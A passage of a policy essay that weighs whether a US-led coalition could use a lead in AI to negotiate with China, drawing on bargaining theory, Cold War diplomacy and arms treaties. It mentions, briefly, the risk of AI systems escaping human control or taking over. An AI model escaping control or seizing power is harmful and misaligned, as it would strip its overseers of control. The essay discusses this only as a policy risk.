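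Securing the model weights would not be enough to protect a lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the most important algorithmic ideas are simple enough to pass on in an hour-long phone call, and that Chinese engineers are skilled enough to use them. A long pause would give spies more time to steal these ideas.

The need for secrecy also conflicts with one way of slowing the race between companies. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the careful pace, since none could get ahead. But China would read the same publications. An allied project could in principle share everything among its members and nothing with outsiders, though each new member would be another place secrets could leak from.

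### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole plan. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that if the United States races China to build AI as capable as people, "the only winners will be machines". He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. A lead has no value if it only determines which country loses control of its AI first.

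Advocates of a lead can accept that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence and still argue that the side with more time has the best chance of learning how. This will persuade people who think researchers could contain a dangerous model in a laboratory and study it there, because a coalition with two years to spare could run those tests before anyone else had such a model. It won't convince those who think nobody would recover from the first serious failure of containment.

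The disagreement is therefore partly about how long the problem would take to solve. A two-year lead is enough if solving it takes 18 months. If it takes ten years, the coalition will reach the end of its lead with an AI it cannot control and a rival about to build another. It would then need an agreement with China to stop, but would have no lead left to bargain with. Mateusz points out that an AI could be capable of taking over, or of badly destabilising civilisation, without being able to give any country reliable dominance over its rivals. So the danger might come early, and the coalition might have to use its lead on safety before it had gained much leverage from it.

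How the coalition gets ahead also matters. Suppose both sides would otherwise reach dangerous AI in 2030. If chip controls delay China until 2032, the coalition can spend two extra years on safety and still get there at the same time as China. If the coalition instead speeds up enough to arrive in 2028, a two-year pause only brings it back to 2030, so it has no more time than if it hadn't sped up. The pause would still be worth something if safety researchers learn more from a nearly dangerous model than from the weaker ones they would have had in those years. In the main calculations, Gan assumes that researchers learn the same amount from a month of safety work at any level of capability, and on that assumption the coalition gains nothing by speeding up and then pausing.

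## How a widening gap changes what the weaker side will accept

A coalition can use its lead for safety work without China's consent, but an agreement requires China to see that it cannot win and then to prefer the coalition's terms to resistance. Bargaining theory partly supports both the advocates of a lead and their critics, because a wider gap has several effects, some of which make an agreement more likely and others less likely.

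### Outside options and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight when fighting harms both sides. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would lead to and avoid the losses. The same question arises for an arms race or any other expensive contest.

Each side will accept a deal only if it beats its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1. The weaker side would win a contest over it with probability 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 in the contest whoever won. The weaker side's outside option is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the leader's is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the weaker side between 0.3 and 0.5 to a contest, and these deals form the bargaining range.

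For AI, the stake would be some mixture of security, a say in how the technology develops, and a share of its benefits. The contest would be whatever costly action China took instead of accepting terms.

If the gap widens so that the weaker side's chance of winning is only 0.1, the range of deals both sides would accept runs from 0 to 0.2. The range has moved in the leader's favour but is as wide as before, because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. Fearon proves that such a range exists whatever the balance of power, as long as a contest costs both sides something, they can divide the stake, and neither government likes risk for its own sake. In this simplest case, a bigger lead gets the coalition better terms but doesn't change the chance of agreement.

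*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that when states fight over a prize they can't divide, the real obstacle to a peaceful deal is that they can't trust each other to keep it. Two states could avoid war by holding a lottery for the prize, at the same odds that a war would give them, but neither can trust the loser to accept the result. Similarly, only one side can have a decisive lead in AI, but the two governments could in principle divide what superintelligence is used for, even if only one of them had it. The difficulty would be holding that government to the bargain.

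### Three effects of a wider gap

As the gap widens, the weaker side's outside option gets worse, so it will accept a less favorable deal. Advocates rely on this effect. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects that China would take a deal once it knew it could not win, and this claim is correct but incomplete.

But the leader also has reason to demand more. In Fearon's basic model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and its best offer leaves the other side barely better off than fighting would. If the leader makes the offer, it would give 0.3 when the weaker side's chance of winning was 0.4, and nothing when that chance was 0.1. The leader then takes the whole gain from its larger lead, and the weaker side is no keener on the deal than before. A coalition could choose to be more generous.

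Critics can also point out that if the gap is still widening, the weaker side knows next year's terms will be worse than this year's, whatever the leader promises now. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. China could have this fear while being certain that the coalition would never invade.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise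 would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not conclude that it caused the First World War by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He suspects that such fears usually work this way. If so, a widening AI gap is more likely to make Beijing accept dangers it would otherwise avoid than to make it choose war outright.

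### A worked example

Whether the fear of later demands outweighs the weaker side's poor prospects depends mostly on how fast the gap widens. To see why, suppose the stake is worth 1 in every period, say a year, and both sides value a benefit one period away at 0.9 of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the weaker side resisted now, it would have a 0.4 probability of winning the contest, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period. The winner would permanently keep a stake worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, resisting is therefore worth (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to the weaker side.

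Suppose the weaker side's chance will fall to 0.1 next period. Resisting will be worth nothing from then on, so a leader that bargains hard will offer nothing. The most the leader can offer now is the whole stake today, which is worth 1. The weaker side resists because resisting now is worth 3.

If the weaker side's chance will fall only to 0.35, resisting next period will still be worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, and the leader will have to keep offering that much. Getting the whole stake today is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to the weaker side. That is more than the 3 it would get by resisting now, so a deal is possible.

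A binding promise would make the deal possible even with the sudden fall. If the leader could commit to giving the weaker side 0.35 in every period, the promise would be worth 3.5, and the weaker side would accept. The leader would keep 0.65 per period, worth 6.5. If a contest also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1 per period, the leader would get only 5 from fighting now, so both sides gain from the deal.

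The table adds three more cases to these.

| The weaker side's chance of winning | Value of resisting now | Value of the leader's best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4 | 3 | 3.7 | Deal possible |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.35 | 3 | 3.25 | Deal possible |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in one period | 3 | 1 | Resistance |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over four periods, in equal steps | 3 | 3.025 | Deal possible |
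| Falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in one period, with a binding promise of 0.35 | 3 | 3.5 | Deal possible |
| Is already 0.1 and stays there | 0 | 1 | Deal possible |

The weaker side's fall from 0.4 to 0.1 blocks the deal if it happens in one period but not if it takes four. A weaker side that has already fallen to 0.1 has no reason to hold out. So a large gap doesn't rule out an agreement if it has stopped growing, or is growing slowly enough for the leader to compensate the weaker side along the way.

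In the slow case, the leader has to give the weaker side at least 0.975 of the stake in the first period, then 0.9, 0.825 and 0.75, to keep it from resisting. The leader can take everything only after that. This is awkward for the coalition because Aschenbrenner's plan puts the concessions last. China would get its share of the benefits of superintelligence after the coalition had built it, when the coalition would have least need to share them.

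A less greedy leader would help, though not always enough. Powell gives a general condition that allows for the most generous terms a leader could be expected to honour. Bargaining fails when

δ*L*(next) − *L*(now) > *B* − [*L*(now) + *W*(now)].

Here δ is the discount factor, *L* and *W* are what the leader and the weaker side could each get from a contest, and *B* is the total value to be divided. The left side measures how much the leader gains in strength during one period, and the right side is what the two would save by avoiding a contest. In the sudden case, with the leader's cost also at 0.1, *L* rises from 5 to 8. The left side is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so bargaining narrowly fails. If the weaker side's chance fell to 0.15 instead of 0.1, the leader could still get a deal, but only by bargaining generously. Over a fairly wide range of power shifts, then,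 China's expectations of the coalition's behaviour matter as much as the shift itself.

#### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that resisting now settles the outcome. Powell's condition also applies only where each side can use its power to lock in a share. If the weaker side can only refuse and wait, its chance still falls to 0.1, and it gains nothing by refusing. The counterargument therefore holds only if China has some move, such as sabotage or force, that would stop the coalition's advance or offset it for a long time. If China has no such move, the advocates are right that its position will only get worse and that it should accept the best terms it can get.

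The example also treats the weaker side's chances as falling on their own, as when one economy outgrows another, but a lead in AI would come about largely because the coalition chose to build one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that applies to such deliberate shifts in power. If the weaker side could see the leader's build-up perfectly, it could deter the build-up by threatening certain punishment, so there would be no need for war. The danger comes from build-ups that the other side can only partly observe. The coalition could also avoid the problem by widening the gap more slowly, but that would mean giving up part of the plan.

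Even a settled gap may be less stable than the table suggests, because holding it costs money. Powell quotes President Eisenhower's 1953 letter about keeping enough nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union. Eisenhower thought deterrence would work, but he worried that paying for it indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. In the contest without a finish line that Anthropic describes, both sides would face such costs every year, and either might come to prefer a gamble that could end them.

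### Concessions that shift power

Some agreements weaken the side that signs them. If China stopped training its most advanced models, it would be in a weaker position at the next round of talks. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. One of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

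Concessions of this kind don't always lead to war. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which one side keeps demanding a little more territory and grows a little stronger each time. As long as each concession shifts power only slightly, the other side keeps giving way. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts power sharply. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, Powell's formula implies that war is certain only if one concession raises the demanding side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. He considers shifts that large less plausible when the stake is land.

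They are more plausible for superintelligence, if it would give its owner a decisive lead. Sharing information about accidents or agreeing on how to test models for dangerous abilities would barely change the balance of power, but giving up the attempt to build superintelligence could change it completely. So China might agree to modest safety measures while it is behind and still refuse the nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner wants, even if the coalition offered a great deal in return.

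A settlement can also shift power inside a country. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to keep office if the country fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may choose to fight even when a settlement would leave the country richer, because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to look after it once in power. This would explain why the Communist Party might reject Amodei's 2024 terms if it expected to lose power under them, even if China as a country would benefit.

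### Whether China would know that it had lost

So far we have assumed that both sides agree on the weaker side's chance of winning a contest. Suppose instead that the gap is large and settled, and that the coalition correctly puts China's chance at 0.1 while Beijing still puts it at 0.4. Beijing will refuse any share below 0.3 and the coalition will offer at most 0.2, so there is no deal. There would be one if both believed 0.1 or both believed 0.4. A deal is impossible whenever the weaker side's estimate of its chance exceeds the leader's estimate by more than the combined cost of a contest.

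Fearon argues that fully rational governments would disagree like this only if each had information the other lacked. He accepts that ordinary analysts might also read the same complicated evidence differently. Both sources of disagreement seem likely with AI, because each side withholds some of its models and no public measurement shows how many months of lead would be decisive.

His historical case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, which Japan started and won. Russian leaders, like most European observers, believed Russia would almost certainly win. In a series of exchanges in 1903, they refused to make any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria because they thought Japan, as the weaker side, would have to settle for less. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far reform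 and training had improved their army, but they could not use this knowledge in the talks. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

In 1904, Russia negotiated with Japan from apparent strength and misjudged the balance of power. A coalition that was ahead on every published AI test could make the same mistake by underestimating work that China had not published.

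A coalition that really was far ahead would still have to prove it. In Fearon's model, announcements that a state can make without giving anything up have no effect on bargaining, because a weak state would make them too. A convincing signal has to be one that a weaker state would not want to send. The coalition could demonstrate an unreleased model, but a demonstration good enough to convince Chinese engineers might also teach them something. If it proved that it could break into a Chinese military network, China would repair the weakness. A long public pause might be a better signal, since a country with a two-month lead would fall behind if it stopped for six. Beijing would still need to check that the pause was real, and the pause would use up some of the coalition's lead.

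Taking a hard line in the talks would probably not persuade Beijing either. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which an adversary's toughness in a crisis led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances in a war. Leaders do often revise their view of how willing the adversary is to fight.

The coalition would be unsure how much China was prepared to suffer. In the single-period example, suppose a contest would inflict losses of either 0.1 or 0.3 on the weaker side, and the leader can't tell which. The weaker side would accept an offer of 0.3 in either case, leaving the leader with 0.7. An offer of 0.1 leaves the leader with 0.9 if the weaker side accepts, but 0.5 if the weaker side is resolute (its losses would be only 0.1) and fights. The leader does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance of facing a resolute opponent is below a half. If its lead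 is so large that it would suffer no losses in a contest, the low offer is better until that chance reaches two-thirds. A lead that reduces the leader's losses from conflict can therefore make it more willing to make risky demands.

Better information would not always help the two sides agree. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939 and learned that it could not satisfy him. Chinese officials who studied the coalition's intentions might read Amodei's advice about using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside and conclude that they could not satisfy the coalition either.

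*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if the rivals thought they might still win. In each of these cases, China would also have little reason to accept the coalition's terms. The coalition's leverage depends on China knowing that it is behind and what is at stake, but that knowledge also gives China a reason to resist.

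Their argument is aimed at people who assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and overcome nuclear deterrence. It is much weaker against Anthropic's milder hope that a lead will help with particular issues. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, and attributes that risk more to commitment problems than to hidden information. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so any such prediction calls for caution.

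### What inspectors would learn

Even if two governments agreed about the balance of power and wanted a deal, each would still have to check that the other was keeping it. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a government can let inspectors in.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive new weapon. With good enough inspection, the other side would see the cheating begin and respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave neither side militarily worse off. Aschenbrenner argues for putting off a treaty because breakout would be too easy. On Coe and Vaynman's account, fast breakout means that a treaty needs very close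 inspection, and it rules the treaty out only if inspection that close is unacceptable for some other reason.

Inspections often reveal more than whether a side is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons also shows inspectors how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement. If catching enough violations requires access to fifty sites, and a government can safely open only thirty, no arrangement will satisfy both sides.

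Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger throughout, but its strength did not produce a deal both sides could trust and probably made Iraq more afraid of being inspected.

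A large AI lead would affect the two requirements differently. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a small violation would matter less. Similarly, a coalition that was 24 months ahead could tolerate some Chinese cheating and might accept fairly light inspection. But the stronger the coalition was, the more damage it could do with a map of China's data centres, so China would have more reason to keep inspectors out.

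Chinese inspection of the coalition would be harder still. If a coalition that was already well ahead broke its promises, it could quickly get too far ahead for China to catch up, so China would want to inspect it very closely. Chinese inspectors would examine the newest models and the methods for training them, which are also what give the coalition its lead. The coalition could therefore lose its advantage by letting China verify its restraint. At rough parity, each side would have fewer secrets that the other could not work out for itself.

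Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They accept that inspecting AI in general would be almost impossible, because civilian and military systems look alike and will be everywhere. But they argue that an attempt to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and that governments could keep military computing at separate sites so that inspectors would learn little about it. They also think that states would accept some exposure to avoid such a dangerous race. However, satellites can't show which model the chips in a data centre are training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

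### Which version of the proposal has the better odds

The advocates' case is strongest if both governments can see the gap, it is no longer growing quickly, and China has no way to reverse it. The critics' case is stronger if the gap is growing fast, China can still act to counter it, and nothing would make the coalition keep its promises afterwards. According to figures for late 2026, China's best open-weight model was no further behind in ability than its counterpart had been in January 2025, so the gap between public models was not yet widening in the way that blocks a deal. That would change if AI began to speed up research much more on one side than on the other.

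Aschenbrenner's version of the plan depends on that change. The burst of progress he expects resembles the case in the worked example where the weaker side's chance drops from 0.4 to 0.1 in a single period and it prefers to resist. If the burst were over before Beijing could respond, China would be like the weaker side after its chance has fallen to 0.1, and would have to accept whatever the coalition chose to give it.

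Anthropic's version requires less, because a country can discuss safety or accept limited rules without staking its future on the other side's promises. O'Keefe's plan fits the theory best in one respect, because the allies could deliver chips and access to models while China was still deciding whether to cooperate. But each chip delivered early would reduce the lead that the coalition was bargaining with.

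## Negotiation from strength as a Cold War doctrine

Western governments tried something close to the AI plan against the Soviet Union after 1945. Their doctrine, which they called negotiation from strength, was that a state should build superior power before bargaining with its rival. Its supporters never agreed on what the strength was for. They most hoped it would produce a settlement in Germany, but reaching one took four decades.

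### Deter, persuade or compel

In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told his party's conference at Llandudno that the West should "bring matters to a head and make a final settlement" with Moscow. Only the United States had the atomic bomb at the time, and Churchill thought the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it presented its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb too. He had already called in January for a settlement "before it is too late", as *Serious Drift* reported.

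According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Churchill Speaks Out* (1948), Churchill wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw from Eastern Europe, free its German and Japanese prisoners, and open its territory to ordinary travel and trade. He wanted any discussion of giving up the bomb to wait until after that. In Aschenbrenner's AI plan, the stronger side's concessions also come last.

The Spectator (1948) was sure that Churchill did not mean war, but saw no way to bring matters further to a head without it. Churchill's private answer, which Ruane (2023) describes in *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55*, was an American ultimatum to Stalin. In a 1947 conversation, he urged that the United States threaten to destroy Moscow and other Soviet cities with atomic bombs unless Stalin accepted Western terms for Europe.

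Churchill wanted to use strength to compel, which means making a rival give up something it already holds. Deterring a rival from taking more is usually easier, because the rival can comply by doing nothing. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, as Churchill believed. It did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. But Washington never issued the ultimatum, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

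Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, expected strength to work more slowly, and he ruled out a military showdown. The Otago Daily Times' *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950) reported him saying in February 1950 that the United States was "creating situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement". He thought agreements with Moscow were sound only when they recorded existing facts. The Soviet Union had lifted the Berlin blockade once the blockade no longer benefited it, and had come to terms over Greece and Turkey only after it had tried and failed to control them. Acheson thought Soviet leaders were realistic enough to adjust in the same way elsewhere.

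Acheson saw no point in asking for talks for the time being. Love (1950), summarising Acheson's speeches for a State Department colleague, explained that an American initiative would raise false hopes and could succeed only through dangerous concessions. Acheson thought working agreements would become possible once the West had eliminated all the areas of weakness that tempted Moscow to expand. This condition is very hard to meet because a worried government can nearly always find another weak spot.

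American officials were blunter in secret. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council policy paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid military build-up, described negotiation as "a means of gaining support for a program of building strength". Voters and allies would pay for rearmament only if they believed their governments were willing to make a fair deal, so the West needed terms that the public would consider fair. Officials expected Moscow to refuse or break these terms, because compliance would amount to changing the Soviet system. A Soviet refusal or breach would then help to justify the build-up.

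NSC-68 said that if Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective limits on both atomic and conventional weapons without changing its other policies, the United States would have to think very carefully about whether it could accept the agreement.

The same officials did want a settlement eventually. They hoped that military strength would deter an attack while the West's political and economic success led the Soviet Union to withdraw gradually. An agreement would then record that withdrawal. The Nuclear Museum reproduces their conclusion that convincing evidence of Western strength was the only means short of war that might force Moscow to negotiate acceptable agreements. However, the National Security Council paper states that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to get its way.

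### Coral Bell's explanation

The Australian scholar Coral Bell, a former diplomat, interviewed Acheson and other former officials while studying the doctrine. In *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), she traced how the phrase spread and how far policy followed it.

In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, she said she thought Americans liked the phrase because it combined two theories of diplomacy. Optimists, who saw diplomacy as compromise and reconciliation, could support it for the negotiation, while pessimists, who saw diplomacy as continuing a war by other means, could support it for the strength. Both groups could vote for the same military budget without agreeing on what, if anything, to concede to Moscow. Their disagreement would come into the open only when a government declared itself strong enough to talk, so governments had a good political reason to delay that declaration.

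Several essays in *Power and International Relations* (Ball and Lee, 2014) examine Coral Bell's argument in detail. Ian Hall explains how she distinguished negotiation from strength from containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion. Supporters of containment expected the struggle to end only when politics changed inside the Soviet Union, while supporters of negotiation from strength assumed that the West could reach a settlement with the existing Soviet government.

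In practice, Western policy pursued strength much more than negotiation. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, worked to build up American and allied power but was hostile to negotiating with Moscow. Churchill, the Soviet government and the Western public pressed for talks. When talks took place, Bell found, the participants misunderstood one another and failed to reach a deal.

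The build-up also fell short. In the same collection, Michael Wesley quotes Bell's observation that NATO never raised the forces even its minimal plans required. She blamed the difficulty of running an alliance of democracies. Its members would do only what the most reluctant among them would pay for, and when talks were most promising, their voters might not tolerate them.

Bell placed that moment in the early to mid-1950s. In James Richardson's summary of her thesis, Western leaders were so intent on absolute military strength that they overlooked how strong their overall position already was. By the early 1960s Soviet diplomacy had reduced the agenda to whether West Berlin would keep its special status. Bell concluded that the West's negotiating position was much worse in 1960 than in 1950.

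This comparison is a problem for a doctrine that depends on the stronger side's position improving while it waits. It does not show that the doctrine caused the decline, because the Soviet Union would have built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles whether or not the West had offered talks in 1953.

Churchill's view of the right time to settle with the Soviet Union changed. In 1948 he wanted a settlement before the Soviets got the bomb, which they tested in August 1949. By August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he thought the best hope of a final settlement would come in two or three years. According to *"Supreme Peril in Europe," Says Mr. Churchill*, he expected that Europe would have reasonable defences by then and that the United States would have increased its atomic superiority.

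Bell thought the phrase shaped policy and was more than empty public relations. She also thought it led people to expect a settlement that their governments were doing little to pursue. Hall notes that she was interested in why the idea survived after its failings had become clear.

### The timing dilemma

The record from 1949 to 1953 suggests more generally that states see no need to bargain when they are ahead and think it unsafe when they are behind.

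Early in 1949, when the United States still had the only atomic bombs, Stalin proposed a meeting with Truman. Acheson rejected the proposal as a "political maneuver", as HISTORY.com's *United States rejects proposal for conference with Stalin* (2009) recounts. A year later the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and American officials feared their military position was getting worse, so Acheson advised against seeking talks. By the spring of 1953 the West had rearmed and Stalin was dead. Prime Minister Churchill called for a summit, but Eisenhower refused because he did not think the new Soviet leaders had changed their basic policy.

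Each refusal was defensible. Stalin's proposal may well have been a manoeuvre, and Eisenhower may have been right about Stalin's successors. But Washington refused when it was far ahead, when it thought it was slipping and when it had recovered, so it is hard to say what balance of power would have led it to accept.

A side that expects to grow stronger has reason to delay negotiations, while its rival would like to settle now. The exception is when another year of rivalry would do the stronger-growing side more harm than good. Churchill saw in 1948 that the West's advantage was about to shrink and wanted to use it at once, but the same trend gave Stalin a reason to wait for his own bomb.

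One possible solution is for the rising side to offer concessions in return for an early settlement, though the commitment problem makes this difficult. Another is to negotiate when neither side expects to gain much by waiting.

Secrecy made it even harder to time negotiations. Wesley writes that George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, was not allowed to know how strong the American military was. He could not judge whether the country had the power to meet its commitments, let alone when it would be strong enough to negotiate.

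Earlier hostility could also spoil a later offer. By 1954 Churchill had accepted that Eastern Europe was lost and proposed to meet the Soviet leaders without the Americans. Ruane thinks he was sincere, but Soviet documents show that the Kremlin distrusted his summit diplomacy because of his long record of opposing communism. The leaders of the four powers met at Geneva in July 1955, three months after he left office, but did not settle the future of Germany.

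### Germany from 1952 to 1990

Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, planned to reunify Germany, divided into two states since 1949, through what he called a policy of strength. He wanted to tie West Germany firmly to the Western alliance, and expected that Moscow would have to negotiate over East Germany once the West was strong enough.

On 10 March 1952 Stalin's government sent the United States, Britain and France a note proposing a peace treaty with a united Germany. All foreign troops would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect. Germany could have its own army, but it would have to accept the eastern border drawn in 1945 and stay out of any alliance directed against its wartime enemies, which in effect meant neutrality.

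The three governments replied that free elections had to come before talks on the treaty, that the United Nations had to check whether conditions for the elections existed, and that a united Germany must be free to choose its allies. Moscow accepted the idea of free elections but rejected the UN's role. In July the Western governments proposed an early four-power meeting, but only to discuss the commission that would check the conditions for elections. The exchange of notes ended in September without a meeting. By then West Germany had signed treaties to recover most of its sovereignty and join a European army. The French parliament rejected the army in 1954, and West Germany joined NATO instead the following year. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

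American officials had rejected German neutrality well before the note arrived. The 1950 National Security Council paper called the idea that Germany could be neutral in a divided world "unreal". Briefing notes filed with Love's memorandum give the military reason: Soviet agents could take over a neutral West Germany, and defending the rest of Europe without it would be almost impossible. German manpower and industry would make that defence manageable, although American officials wanted safeguards against a separate German national force. The West's strategy for becoming strong therefore depended on German manpower and industry, which Stalin wanted it to give up.

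Germany reunified on 3 October 1990, inside NATO. People who think this vindicated the policy of strength point out that Moscow accepted what it had tried to prevent with the 1952 note, and that West Germans kept their democracy and their allies throughout. A neutral Germany in 1952 might have come under Soviet pressure with nobody committed to defending it.

This is a serious argument, but reunification in 1990 did not happen the way the doctrine had predicted. East Germans had waited 38 years, which Adenauer had not asked them to do. From 1969 his successors largely gave up his approach and signed agreements with Moscow and with East Germany, whose government he had refused to recognise. Even in 1990 West Germany made concessions. It accepted a limit of 370,000 troops and the existing border with Poland, gave the Soviet Union about 15 billion marks in aid and credit, and agreed that foreign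 NATO troops would not be stationed in the east.

The Soviet Union had also changed a great deal by then. Its economy was failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev had decided not to use force to keep East Germany's rulers in power. In Bell's terms, this looks more like containment succeeding than like negotiation from strength. Western power probably contributed to the change, but it is hard to say which kind of power mattered. Wesley reports that Bell, looking back in the 1990s, thought the economic rise of West Germany and Japan had played an important part by exposing the weakness of the communist economies. She also thought President Reagan's tough language had put pressure on Moscow while his milder actions kept the contest from escalating out of control. Wesley finds this last argument unconvincing because he doubts that Reagan's words would have frightened experienced Soviet leaders and his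 actions calmed them.

The opposing view is that the West missed a real chance in 1952. The historian Rolf Steininger has argued that Stalin may have been willing to give up East Germany to keep West Germany out of the Western alliance, and that Adenauer and the Western powers should have tested the offer. But Gerhard Wettig, working from Soviet records, concluded that the offer was propaganda intended to turn West Germans against their government.

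The Soviet records seem to support Wettig. But the Western governments had not seen those records in 1952, and they might have learned something about what Stalin would accept from a conference on the treaty. The risk was that West Germans would hesitate to sign the treaties while unity was under discussion. A government building up its strength will often face this choice, and it can easily take an offer as a sign that the pressure is working and that a better offer will follow.

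### What carries over to AI

"Negotiating from strength" has almost the same double appeal in AI policy as it had in the Cold War. People who want a treaty with China and people who want to defeat it can both support export controls and a longer lead. They don't have to settle their differences until somebody decides that the lead is long enough. Anthropic has at least set a target of 12 to 24 months, but it also describes a contest with no finish line, and President Trump's reason for staying ahead applies to a lead of any size. Advocates who want to avoid repeating the 1950s should say in advance what lead would be enough and what the coalition would then offer.

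A country can also be ahead by one measure and behind by another. In 1950 the United States led the Soviet Union in atomic weapons but had far weaker ground forces in Europe, so officials who wanted to delay negotiations could always point to that weakness. An American official today could similarly point to the small American lead in models and ignore the large one in compute.

Bell also wrote that "the prospect of loss is a stronger motive in international affairs" than the hope of gain, and that a country might stake its survival on resisting encroachment by a dangerous enemy. If she was right, China would fight harder to keep what it has than the coalition would to take it away. China should then find it easier to accept a limit on systems that nobody has built yet than to close existing laboratories, or to end domestic surveillance as Amodei's coalition would require.

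The biggest difference is speed. The exchange of notes in 1952 took about six months, which mattered little when the military balance took years to change. In late 2026 the gap between the two countries' public models was perhaps three to seven months. Talks at the pace of 1952 could begin with the coalition ahead and end at parity. If AI sped up research much more on one side, they could end with that side holding a decisive lead. Western governments turned down talks in 1949 and again in 1953 and still got a summit in 1955. A coalition that put off an AI deal for a few years might no longer have a lead to bargain with, or might no longer need China's agreement.

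That second possibility is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Cold War comparison. The West never became strong enough to make Moscow accept its terms on Germany while the Soviet Union was still stable. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would quickly make the coalition that strong. If he is right, the moment of sufficient strength, which kept receding in the 1950s, would arrive, though China might act before then.

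NATO's new divisions might have alarmed Moscow, but an AI build-up also carries two risks that they did not. AI systems could escape human control, and an American company's release could strengthen China's own AI, because a Chinese developer can distill the released model.

Finally, each side in the Cold War could defend what it held during a long deadlock, so the two went almost four decades without settling the German question or going to war over it. A decisive lead in AI would leave the weaker side unable to defend what it held.

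## What past arms agreements show about gaps in power

The quarrel over Germany was about territory and alliances. An AI agreement with China would limit a technology that both sides were still improving, so weapons treaties are a closer comparison. The relevant facts about each treaty are how far ahead the stronger side was, whether its lead was growing, what it gave up, and whether the weaker side signed and complied.

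### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In November 1921 the United States opened a conference of naval powers in Washington by offering to destroy much of its own fleet. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the plan. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, proposed to scrap 15 older ships and 15 battleships and battle cruisers that were still under construction. The United States had already spent over $330 million on the unfinished ships, and some were more than 80% complete. In total it would scrap about 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. No country would start another battleship or battle cruiser for ten years.

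Hughes wanted the American, British and Japanese fleets to stay at a ratio of 10:10:6. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put its existing fleet at 70.5% of the American one. Japan's navy thought it needed at least 70% to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had made much the same calculation, so it insisted on 60%.

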